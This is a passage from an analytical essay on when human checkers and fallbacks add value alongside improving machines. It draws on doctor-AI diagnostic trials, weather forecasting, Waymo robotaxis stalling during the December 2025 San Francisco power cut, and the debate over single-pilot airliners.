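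The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study made 736 decisions, and the reported counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of them and wrong in 92. The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's errors, about a third, but gave wrong final answers in 67 of the cases where CORA was right, about a tenth. They therefore made 36 more errors than CORA did. At those rates, the doctors would have improved on CORA only if it had been wrong more than about 24% of the time, but it was wrong 12.5% of the time.

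The sources CORA cited had a mixed effect on whether doctors caught its mistakes. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A better system will probably find more convincing sources for its remaining mistakes, which would make those mistakes harder to catch.

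Li and colleagues found that experience mattered much less once doctors could see OrthoPilot's answers. The most experienced doctors outscored residents by 9.2 percentage points without the system and by only 3.3 points with it. The system had an advantage in this comparison because they had built it on records from the same hospital. At 60 other hospitals, its diagnostic accuracy averaged 73% and ranged from 46% to 94%.

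Reviews of this research reach similar but cautious conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified. In the studies that also tested AI alone, people with AI did not always outperform it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial on managing patients' treatment, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. The doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

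There is less evidence about law. Kahn reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared lawyers with four AI products on legal research. The lawyers scored 69%, ChatGPT 74% and the best specialised product 78%. The lawyers could use digital search tools but not these products. Nobody tested a lawyer checking an AI's report, so the comparison doesn't show whether that would help. The study also left out some of the most widely used legal products.

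The models in these trials are well behind those of late 2026. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly small open model. A version that ran on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. If doctors corrected its wrong answers and spoiled its right ones at the same rates as before, they would lower its accuracy even more.

### What short experiments leave out

In most of these trials, the doctor and the AI read the same text. A doctor in a real emergency department can also examine the patient, notice that she is confused, or call her daughter. Written cases therefore probably underestimate what doctors add where the AI sees only the records. They also leave out decisions with no agreed right answer. The 2024 meta-analysis required results for people alone and AI alone, so it left out tasks that people and AI can only do together.

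The experiments are far too small to measure how well people prevent rare disasters. If a system made a catastrophic error once in 10,000 cases, the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study would have only about a 7% chance of including one. The experiments show that doctors make ordinary results worse when they overrule a better system, but not whether doctors would catch a catastrophic error.

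Larger trials in working hospitals usually keep the doctor in charge. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 8,240 patients to ordinary care or care with OrthoPilot. The system shortened hospital stays and reduced the doctors' workload, but doctors made the final decisions in both groups, so the trial can't show what would happen without them. Better decisions also may not quickly lead to better health. In a large trial described in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term results for patients.

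An hour-long session also can't show how people change over years, as they learn a machine's weaknesses or lose the skill to work without it. The best evidence of those changes comes from fields where people have worked with improving machines for decades.

### Chess and weather forecasting

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a match. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer during the games. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls that they drew 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

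In 2005, people could still add a great deal to a chess program. An online "freestyle" tournament that year allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the programs and making them look more deeply at particular positions. He added that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a laptop.

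Chess programs have improved enormously since then, and the gain from adding a human has become hard to detect. It has lasted longest, if anywhere, in correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think about each move. But nearly all games in recent finals of its world championship have ended in draws. These draws don't prove that the players add nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person has almost no room to improve the results of programs that rarely lose.

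The chess record is too limited to show when adding a person to a chess program stopped helping. Freestyle tournaments were few, and the teams used different programs and hardware. To measure what a person added, organisers would have had to enter the same program on the same computer without the person, year after year.

Weather forecasting has a much better record, because forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. They start from a computer's forecast and adjust it. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak and colleagues, 2014) compared adjusted forecasts from an American government centre with those of the computer models alone. Over two decades, the forecasters' predictions of an inch or more of rain the next day were 20% to 40% better than those of the two main American models, and 5% to 15% better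 than those of the leading European one.

Weather forecasters kept improving on the models' forecasts for decades, even as the models got better. One likely reason is that forecasters had better forecasts to start from each year and could learn the models' recurring errors. They also improved temperature forecasts a lot when they changed them by 8°F or more, which suggests they were often right to think something unusual was happening.

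But the gain depended on what the forecasters were compared with. A computer can also correct a model's habitual errors, by comparing its past forecasts with the weather that followed, and can combine several models. The forecasters failed to beat the best corrected combinations available at about the same time. A weather service that compared its staff only with the raw models would have overestimated how much they added, because a better use of the same models would have matched them. The standard has since risen again, because AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the best conventional model on most measures.

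## The value of a person who can take over when a machine fails

A hospital whose doctors no longer improve on its diagnostic system may still need them when the system goes down. A doctor who checks the system's diagnoses has to correct its errors without changing too many of its correct answers. If the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, the doctor should rarely overrule it. But a doctor who takes over only when the system stops or reaches its limit can be very useful with the same 75% accuracy, because the alternative may be no diagnosis at all.

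A person kept as a fallback makes a difference only when something goes wrong, unlike a checker, who can make a difference in any case. The experiments on doctors and AI averaged over ordinary cases, so they are a poor guide to the value of a fallback, which a machine can need even if it is much better than people on average.

### What a fallback is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the machine fails during an operation, and *L* the loss that a successful takeover avoids. Let *r* now stand for the chance that the person recovers the situation, rather than for the machine's reliability. If keeping the person available costs *m* per operation, the net value of the fallback per operation is

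*p*·*r*·*L* − *m*.

Suppose the machine improves until it fails a hundredth as often as before, and the person, who now gets little practice, recovers from half of the failures instead of nine in ten.

| Situation | *p* | *r* | *L* | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | $10 million | $9,000 |
| Better machine | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $10 million | $50 |
| Better machine, with more depending on it | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $1 billion | $5,000 |

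If the person costs $500 per operation, they are worth the expense with the early machine but not with the better one, unless much more has come to depend on the better machine. The person's value falls from $9,000 to $50 mostly because failures become rarer. If the person had kept all their skill, their value would still have fallen to $90.

A person who already recovers most failures can't offset a large fall in the failure rate, *p*, by becoming more skilled, because the share of failures they recover, *r*, can't exceed 1. Only growth in the potential loss, *L*, can offset it. If *p* halves every year while *L* grows by half, the value of the fallback falls by only a quarter each year.

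The machine's owner also has to use a failure rate *p* that the evidence supports. After 20,000 operations without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a person who could recover from half of all failures would be worth $50,000 per operation if each failure could cost $1 billion.

### How people lose the ability to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why *r* tends to fall as machines improve. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions. An experienced operator can bring such a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic system may have become a beginner again. If the plant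 then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was wrong.

Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

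Takeovers also come when the work is hardest, because the machine does the easy work and something is usually wrong by the time a person takes over. Bainbridge observed that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither.

A reliable machine gives people little practice at taking over when it fails. If the machine failed once in 1,000 operations, someone who attends 200 operations a year would deal with a failure once every five years on average. If it failed once in 100,000, the average would be once every 500 years.

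The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. A hospital could be in the same position. Its senior doctors learned to diagnose without AI, so testing them without it today may overstate how well their successors will cope without it in twenty years.

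Bainbridge proposes letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, training them on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training must also cover general strategies. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training. The formula supports this if the stakes are high. With one failure in 100,000 operations, training that raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth $40 per operation when *L* is $10 million and $4,000 when it is $1 billion.

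Bainbridge's argument explains why skill should fade but not how fast, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is only an assumption. A doctor's diagnostic judgment may fade more slowly than an operator's sense of timing. Operators who face frequent alarms don't have this problem, because they get plenty of practice at taking over.

### Failures that strike many machines at once

The number of machines that fail together can matter more than how often each one fails. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any hour, and its staff can help 30 an hour. If the failures are independent, about ten machines need help in a typical hour, and the staff can almost always help them all. If instead all 1,000 machines need help in the same hour, once every hundred hours, the average is still ten an hour and *p* is still 1%, but the staff can help only 30 of the 1,000, so *r*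 drops to 3%.

When one event, such as a power cut or a faulty update, disables many machines, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such a failure can also raise the loss per machine. Other drivers can get around one stalled car, but several hundred can block the routes that ambulances and repair crews need.

Dependence raises *L* further. If most people in a city stop driving and the fleet stalls during an earthquake, they have no easy way to leave. Smith recalls in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a committee advising the US Department of Transportation recommended studying how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations. A city can limit *L* by keeping other ways to travel, which may be cheaper than keeping thousands of people ready to rescue stalled cars.

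### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis are a good test of these ideas because they crash much less often than human drivers but still rely on people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. When a situation is unclear, the car sends a request, an assistant answers, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars.

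On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

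Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

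If 70 assistants were on duty that evening and ignored every other city, each would have had about 12 of those 829 cars. They were presumably as skilled as they had been at noon, so the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge doesn't explain the delays. There were too few of them to handle so many requests at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

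*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Firefighters and other city staff moved some of the cars themselves.

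The power cut also put pressure on these people. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%, mostly for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. Waymo's own facilities lost power, so it began recalling cars at around 3 pm. Smith adds that if the mobile networks had failed as well, no remote assistant could have reached the cars. Human backup is least useful when the event that disables the machines also disables or distracts the people meant to help.

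Many of the cars had not failed in the ordinary sense, because they already had a procedure for dark signals. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had just begun to deploy its cars. They were partly a form of checking, and with a much larger fleet they became a cause of the stoppages. To allow for this, let *W* be the harm a car does while it waits for help that doesn't come in time. Leaving aside the cost of staff, asking for help is then worthwhile only if

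*r*·*L* > (1 − *r*)·*W*.

On a normal day, an assistant answers promptly, so *r* is high, and a short wait does little harm. During the power cut, prompt answers became less likely (*r* fell) and waiting did more harm (*W* rose), so a car that could have crossed safely on its own would have done better to cross without asking.

A remote assistant's answer also has to be correct. Seven companies told a US senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, casts doubt on this, citing a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their assistants help, so outsiders can't estimate *p* for the cases where the cars rely on people.

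### What changed after the power cut

Waymo responded partly by involving people less. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests for remote assistance. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that one of Waymo's directors told a city hearing in March that cars at dark lights in a regionwide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an alert for sudden surges in requests so that its staff can act sooner. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize problems.

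Officials wanted companies to have more staff available. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, said that Waymo needed to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies", according to The Voice of San Francisco. New state rules require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). After an order from local emergency officials, companies must direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. Some provisions take effect later than others.

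These responses are compatible. Software is better suited to a problem that hundreds of cars meet at once and that engineers already understand, while people are more useful for problems nobody has prepared for. But each fix covers only the kind of failure that prompted it, and instructions for dark traffic lights would not have solved two other problems Waymo had in San Francisco. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July weekend. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November and that the company paused its service there again.

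Cars that run the same software may also make the same mistake without stopping. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how three Waymos entered the same construction closure on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt, but the state barred the company's cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incidents of this kind. A remote assistant who waits for requests can't prevent such a mistake if the car doesn't detect a problem.

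### Alternatives to a person

A second machine could take over instead of a person. If it handles 99% of the first machine's failures, a human fallback worth $5,000 per operation is then worth only $50, assuming people recover from the remaining failures just as often. They may well do worse, since a situation that neither machine can handle is probably hard for a person too. The second machine doesn't get bored or lose its skills, but it may share the first one's flaws, as separately written programs often do. It also needs a separate power supply and source of data. A person at the scene usually has this independence, but a remote assistant for a self-driving car depends on the same network as the car.

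Some machines can just stop when they fail. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, because nobody then has to understand an unfamiliar emergency in a hurry. A lift can stop safely, which helps explain why it no longer needs an operator, but an aircraft in flight can't. Robotaxis are in between. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time, but this works only if the car can get to the roadside without help. Smith argues that merely stopping in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should not count as reaching a safe state.

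Whether a stop is safe also depends on how many machines stop and who needs them. One robotaxi can park without doing harm, but if a thousand stop at once, there may not be enough space for them all. A diagnostic system that shuts down instead of giving a wrong answer is safe as long as doctors can diagnose the patients themselves. Otherwise, the patients go without a diagnosis.

Engineers can also make failures unfold more slowly, which raises *r* by giving people time to understand them. If a plant can run for several minutes without intervention, an operator may be able to work out what is wrong. For somewhat faster failures, Bainbridge suggested well-rehearsed responses that give the operator more time. If a failure does its damage within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge thought that if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure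 are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A slow failure helps only if operators can see it, and automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

### When people can no longer help

A long record without takeovers may mean that a machine hardly ever fails, but it doesn't show whether people could still cope if it did. To find out, a hospital could switch off its diagnostic system for a planned shift, keeping the system's answers available in case of danger, and see how the doctors manage. If they manage well, the hospital can weigh the cost of keeping them ready against the small chance of needing them. If they don't, sending them home would remove little protection, but the hospital would still bear the full harm of a system failure.

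Training can't always restore a person's ability to take over. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person who corrects a machine's work must effectively be as capable at the task as the machine, while a person who only aborts the task just has to recognise an error. A doctor can keep practising diagnosis, but nobody could learn to coordinate thousands of robotaxis second by second. People may still be able to stop the machine in such tasks, but this is useful only if stopping is safe.

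Where people could still learn to take over, *r* is not fixed, because it depends partly on how much the owner spends on training. Suppose a machine fails once in 100,000 operations and each failure could cost $1 billion. Because takeovers are so rare, the owner cuts training until the staff would recover only 4% of failures. The staff are then worth $400 per operation and cost $500, so the owner has a reason to dismiss them. But if more training raised their total cost to $2,000 per operation and let them recover 90% of failures, they would be worth $9,000, a net gain of $7,000. The owner would be dismissing them because they had lost most of their ability to help, although help was needed as much as before.

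## Why airliners still carry two pilots

On a normal airline flight, a pilot takes off by hand, switches on the autopilot within a few minutes and leaves it on until shortly before landing. The autopilot follows a route the crew has entered into a computer. It can also land the plane on suitably equipped runways, though pilots mostly use it this way in poor visibility. One pilot, the "pilot flying", controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or through the autopilot. The other, the "pilot monitoring", talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists and watches for mistakes by the machine or the other pilot.

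Fatal accidents have become extremely rare. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. Airlines long ago dropped the flight engineer who sat behind the pilots, but they still pay for two pilots. The second pilot is a good case for checking whether a human fallback becomes less valuable as machines improve.

### Two proposals for flying with one pilot

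European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial plane with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to look into relaxing this requirement, according to ALPA's *Made in the EU* (2023). ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, opposes relaxing it.

Under the first of two proposals, "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. Under the second, "single-pilot operations" (SiPO), the aircraft would have only one pilot from take-off to landing. EASA commissioned a study of both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which published its final reports in June 2025.

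*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers the cruise proposal. The researchers described how a two-pilot crew handles about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two flight simulators. One experiment covered sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other covered normal flight and equipment failures.

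Airlines already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would leave the other pilot alone for about two and a half hours, and the researchers found several problems with this.

The pilot flying might become incapacitated. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and cameras and eye trackers were less accurate than a person in the next seat. Pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one in 200 of the proposed solo periods. But the survey didn't define the term, and pilots probably counted some colleagues who were just very tired.

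In the simulator too, pilots in 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

Waking the other pilot doesn't bring immediate help. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most participants in one experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. But crews in the experiment responded to an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been asleep. The experiment was small, and the pilot who had slept was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

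A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulation, a passenger fell ill and a pilot who was alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilot corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together.

### What the study established

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This finding concerns demonstrated reliability and doesn't establish that flying with one pilot in cruise would be less safe. Rutten and colleagues note repeatedly that manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they could not judge how well these would work. They also could not say whether the extra chances to sleep would leave pilots better rested, which would count in the proposal's favour.

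*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) considers flights with only one pilot on board. If that pilot collapses during take-off or landing, something else has to take control almost instantly. The plane would therefore need to abandon a take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. The report concludes that the plane would have to be capable of autonomous flight, with the pilot there mainly to make decisions in unforeseen situations.

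Another option is to use a pilot on the ground as the backup. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would save nothing. Sharing one among several flights would be cheaper, but would depend on a secure and reliable radio link. One storm or network failure could also make many flights need help at once, just as many Waymo cars needed help from remote assistants at once during the San Francisco power cut.

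EASA has since turned to a "smart cockpit", which would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and performance, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Before it considers smaller crews, the agency wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights that the technology makes flying safer. Such flights could show how often the system misses a drowsy pilot or raises a false alarm, but they would show less about how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

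Progress toward reduced crews has been slow. In January 2025, EASA moved its decision on them from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The agency then paused its work on smart cockpit rules (EASA, 2026, *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)*). It is still working on requirements for AI in aviation, and companies demonstrated AI systems for cockpits in Cologne in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

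### What accident statistics leave out

Investigators find human error in roughly 70% to 80% of airline accidents, but that figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. If a pilot notices a failing instrument and switches to a spare, the flight lands on time and never enters the accident statistics.

A better count comes from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. In 2013, a working group of American regulators and industry experts used such observations and reported that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction, minor or serious, on about 20% of normal flights. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA later compared this with ten years of accident records and calculated that pilots handle roughly 150,000 malfunctions for every accident in which human error plays a part.

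That ratio doesn't reveal how many accidents pilots prevent, because many of the malfunctions would have been harmless anyway. Let *N* be the number of flights a year, *s* the share with a malfunction, and *q* the share of those malfunctions that would have caused a fatal accident if no crew had dealt with them. Crews then prevent *N*·*s*·*q* fatal accidents a year. If they cause *A* others, they prevent more than they cause as long as

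*q* > *A*/(*N*·*s*).

Even if crews had caused all seven fatal accidents in 2024, they would still have prevented more than they caused if one in every 1.2 million malfunctions would have been fatal without them. It would be surprising if the true share were lower, since malfunctions include engine failures.

However, this calculation compares today's aircraft with and without a crew, and nobody proposes flying them without pilots. Engineers designed these aircraft assuming that pilots would handle certain faults, and could design others that handle more faults automatically. The case for a second pilot also depends only on the accidents that a lone pilot with better automation would fail to prevent, and there is no good estimate of how many there would be.

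Records of incapacitated pilots are more direct evidence. Rutten and colleagues cite American data from the 1980s. On scheduled airlines, 51 pilots became incapacitated in flight, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot. Charter flights that ended safely may be missing from the records, so the real difference is probably smaller. The planes also had no system that could land them in an emergency.

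### Two emergencies

In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring and damaged the fuel and hydraulic systems. The aircraft's computers produced dozens of fault messages, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. The landing-distance software at first gave no answer, but after the crew revised the entries, it showed that the plane could stop with about 100 metres of runway left. They landed, and all 469 people on board were unhurt.

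Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, because a senior captain was assessing the crew and another was supervising the assessment. No one can know how two pilots, or one, would have managed. But pilots could divide the work, with one flying, another reading the messages, and a third questioning whether an instruction made sense with so much of the plane damaged.

In June 2009, Air France flight 447 also had more than one pilot, but the takeover failed. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its speed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable data. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

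The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't work out what was happening either. Less than three minutes later the plane hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

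The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. If the crew had held the same angle and engine power, the plane would probably have kept flying until the readings came back. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This is the lack of practice that Bainbridge warned about. A second pilot can't make up for it if both pilots have had the same training and spent the same years watching an autopilot.

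### When the crew is the danger

Two pilots can also fail together. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressure control on the wrong setting. Both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot kept flying the plane until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people on board. Some newer aircraft descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure, which would have been more useful than a third pilot, who would have been short of oxygen too.

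In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people. Some would count this as an argument for automation, since a system that could stop a pilot from flying into the ground might have saved them. It is also a reason not to leave any pilot alone, as the cruise proposal would for hours at a time.

In small aircraft, a machine can already take over from a pilot. Garmin's Autoland system chooses an airport, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands the plane and stops it on the runway. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically.

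Its first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged and landed the plane near Denver, although both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. According to the operator, they chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icy conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had dropped. The event showed that the system can land a plane in difficult conditions, but didn't test whether it can detect that a pilot is incapacitated.

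In a small plane with one pilot, such a system is valuable even if it often fails, because the alternative is usually a crash. To replace an airliner's second pilot, it would have to be much more reliable. Suppose a lone airline pilot became incapacitated once in a million flights. If the system landed safely 95% of the time, this would cause a fatal accident once in 20 million flights, raising the present rate by almost 30%. If it succeeded 99.9% of the time, the increase would be less than 1%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it was this reliable would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Engineers could run many of those with a healthy pilot on board, so proof is feasible, at least for pilots who are completely incapacitated. It would be harder to prove that the system could cope with a drowsy or confused pilot who keeps pressing buttons.

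### Other reasons for the second pilot

Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping two pilots. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, chair of its aviation section, calls the manufacturers' plans "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The unions argue on safety grounds, but, as Crootof and colleagues observed, such arguments can also protect jobs.

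Airlines and manufacturers have a financial interest in smaller crews, since pilots are expensive and planes that need fewer of them would attract buyers. But the savings may be smaller than they hope. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from the cruise proposal unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

Union pressure probably affected how the European study was presented. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) says the researchers agreed with EASA to avoid social media and conference presentations because the topic was sensitive. But their consultation group included Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as pilots' associations, and the problems the study identified are specific enough for a manufacturer to answer with data. ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) warns that pressure for smaller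 crews has continued despite the study's result.

Passengers' trust may matter too. Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, says passengers "won't accept" a lone pilot. But if that were the main reason for the rule, cargo planes could have switched first, and the European rule covers commercial cargo jets too. Fear of liability might also make manufacturers cautious, because a company that removed a pilot could expect more of the blame after a crash, but it didn't stop Airbus and Dassault from bringing their proposal to the regulator.

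Certification rules prevent airlines from flying with one pilot, but regulators can change those rules. According to Rutten and colleagues, one of the main reasons for requiring two pilots is the number of people who could die. Regulators have approved several small jets for a single pilot, and these carry far fewer passengers than an airliner. In the fallback formula, the potential loss *L* is 10 to 100 times as large for an airliner as for these jets, so a second pilot can be worth having on an airliner even if it is more reliable than they are.

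In September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly older Cessna Citation jets designed for two, but this decision is weaker evidence for a second pilot than it seems. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that these jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as models approved for one pilot. A single pilot was flying in both groups, so the figures don't show what a second pilot adds. They suggest that a lone pilot is safer in a cockpit designed for one, but even that is uncertain, because the FAA counted accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour and also found improper training and falsified records among the exemption holders. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in October the head of the FAA supported exploring another way to let single pilots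 fly these jets.

Safety therefore seems to best explain why the rule has lasted, since it accounts better than anything else for the difference between small jets and airliners. Unions and public opinion also make the rule harder to change.

### Is the second pilot becoming less valuable?

Autopilots have improved for decades without making the second pilot unnecessary, partly because the second pilot is a backup for the other pilot as well as for the autopilot. Four of the five main problems that EASA listed come from the pilot's body: incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep and the need for a toilet. An autopilot that fails half as often does not make a pilot less likely to have a heart attack. This need for a second pilot would remain however well the autopilot did its present job, and would shrink only if machines could also detect that a pilot is unfit and land the plane safely.

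A plane that could fly and land without its only pilot would also weaken the case for keeping that pilot. It would need the pilot only for surprises, and hours of watching a screen are poor preparation for those. Flying with one pilot might then be a short stage before flying with none, or one that airlines would do better to skip.

How long the second pilot stays also depends on what regulators mean by "equivalent" safety. EASA's standard is the safety of today's two-pilot flights. Suppose smart cockpits cut the fatal accident rate from 0.17 per million flights to 0.10 with two pilots, and to 0.15 with one. One-pilot flights would then meet the standard, because they would be safer than today's flights, but they would have 50% more fatal accidents than two-pilot flights with the same cockpit.

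At 40 million flights a year, the second pilot would prevent two fatal accidents a year. If that pilot added $500 to the cost of each flight, airlines would spend $20 billion a year to prevent those accidents. With 150 deaths in each accident, that comes to about $67 million per life saved, several times what American transport regulators are usually willing to spend. Someone who cares only about results could therefore decide to remove the second pilot while that pilot was still saving about 300 lives a year, if the money would save more lives elsewhere.

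## Human roles that were removed from lifts, cockpits and trains

Airlines still pay for a second pilot, but most lifts no longer have an operator, new airliners have no flight engineer, and some metro trains run with no staff on board. In the last three cases, a machine took over a person's work, but improvements in the machine only partly explain when the person left.

### Lift operators

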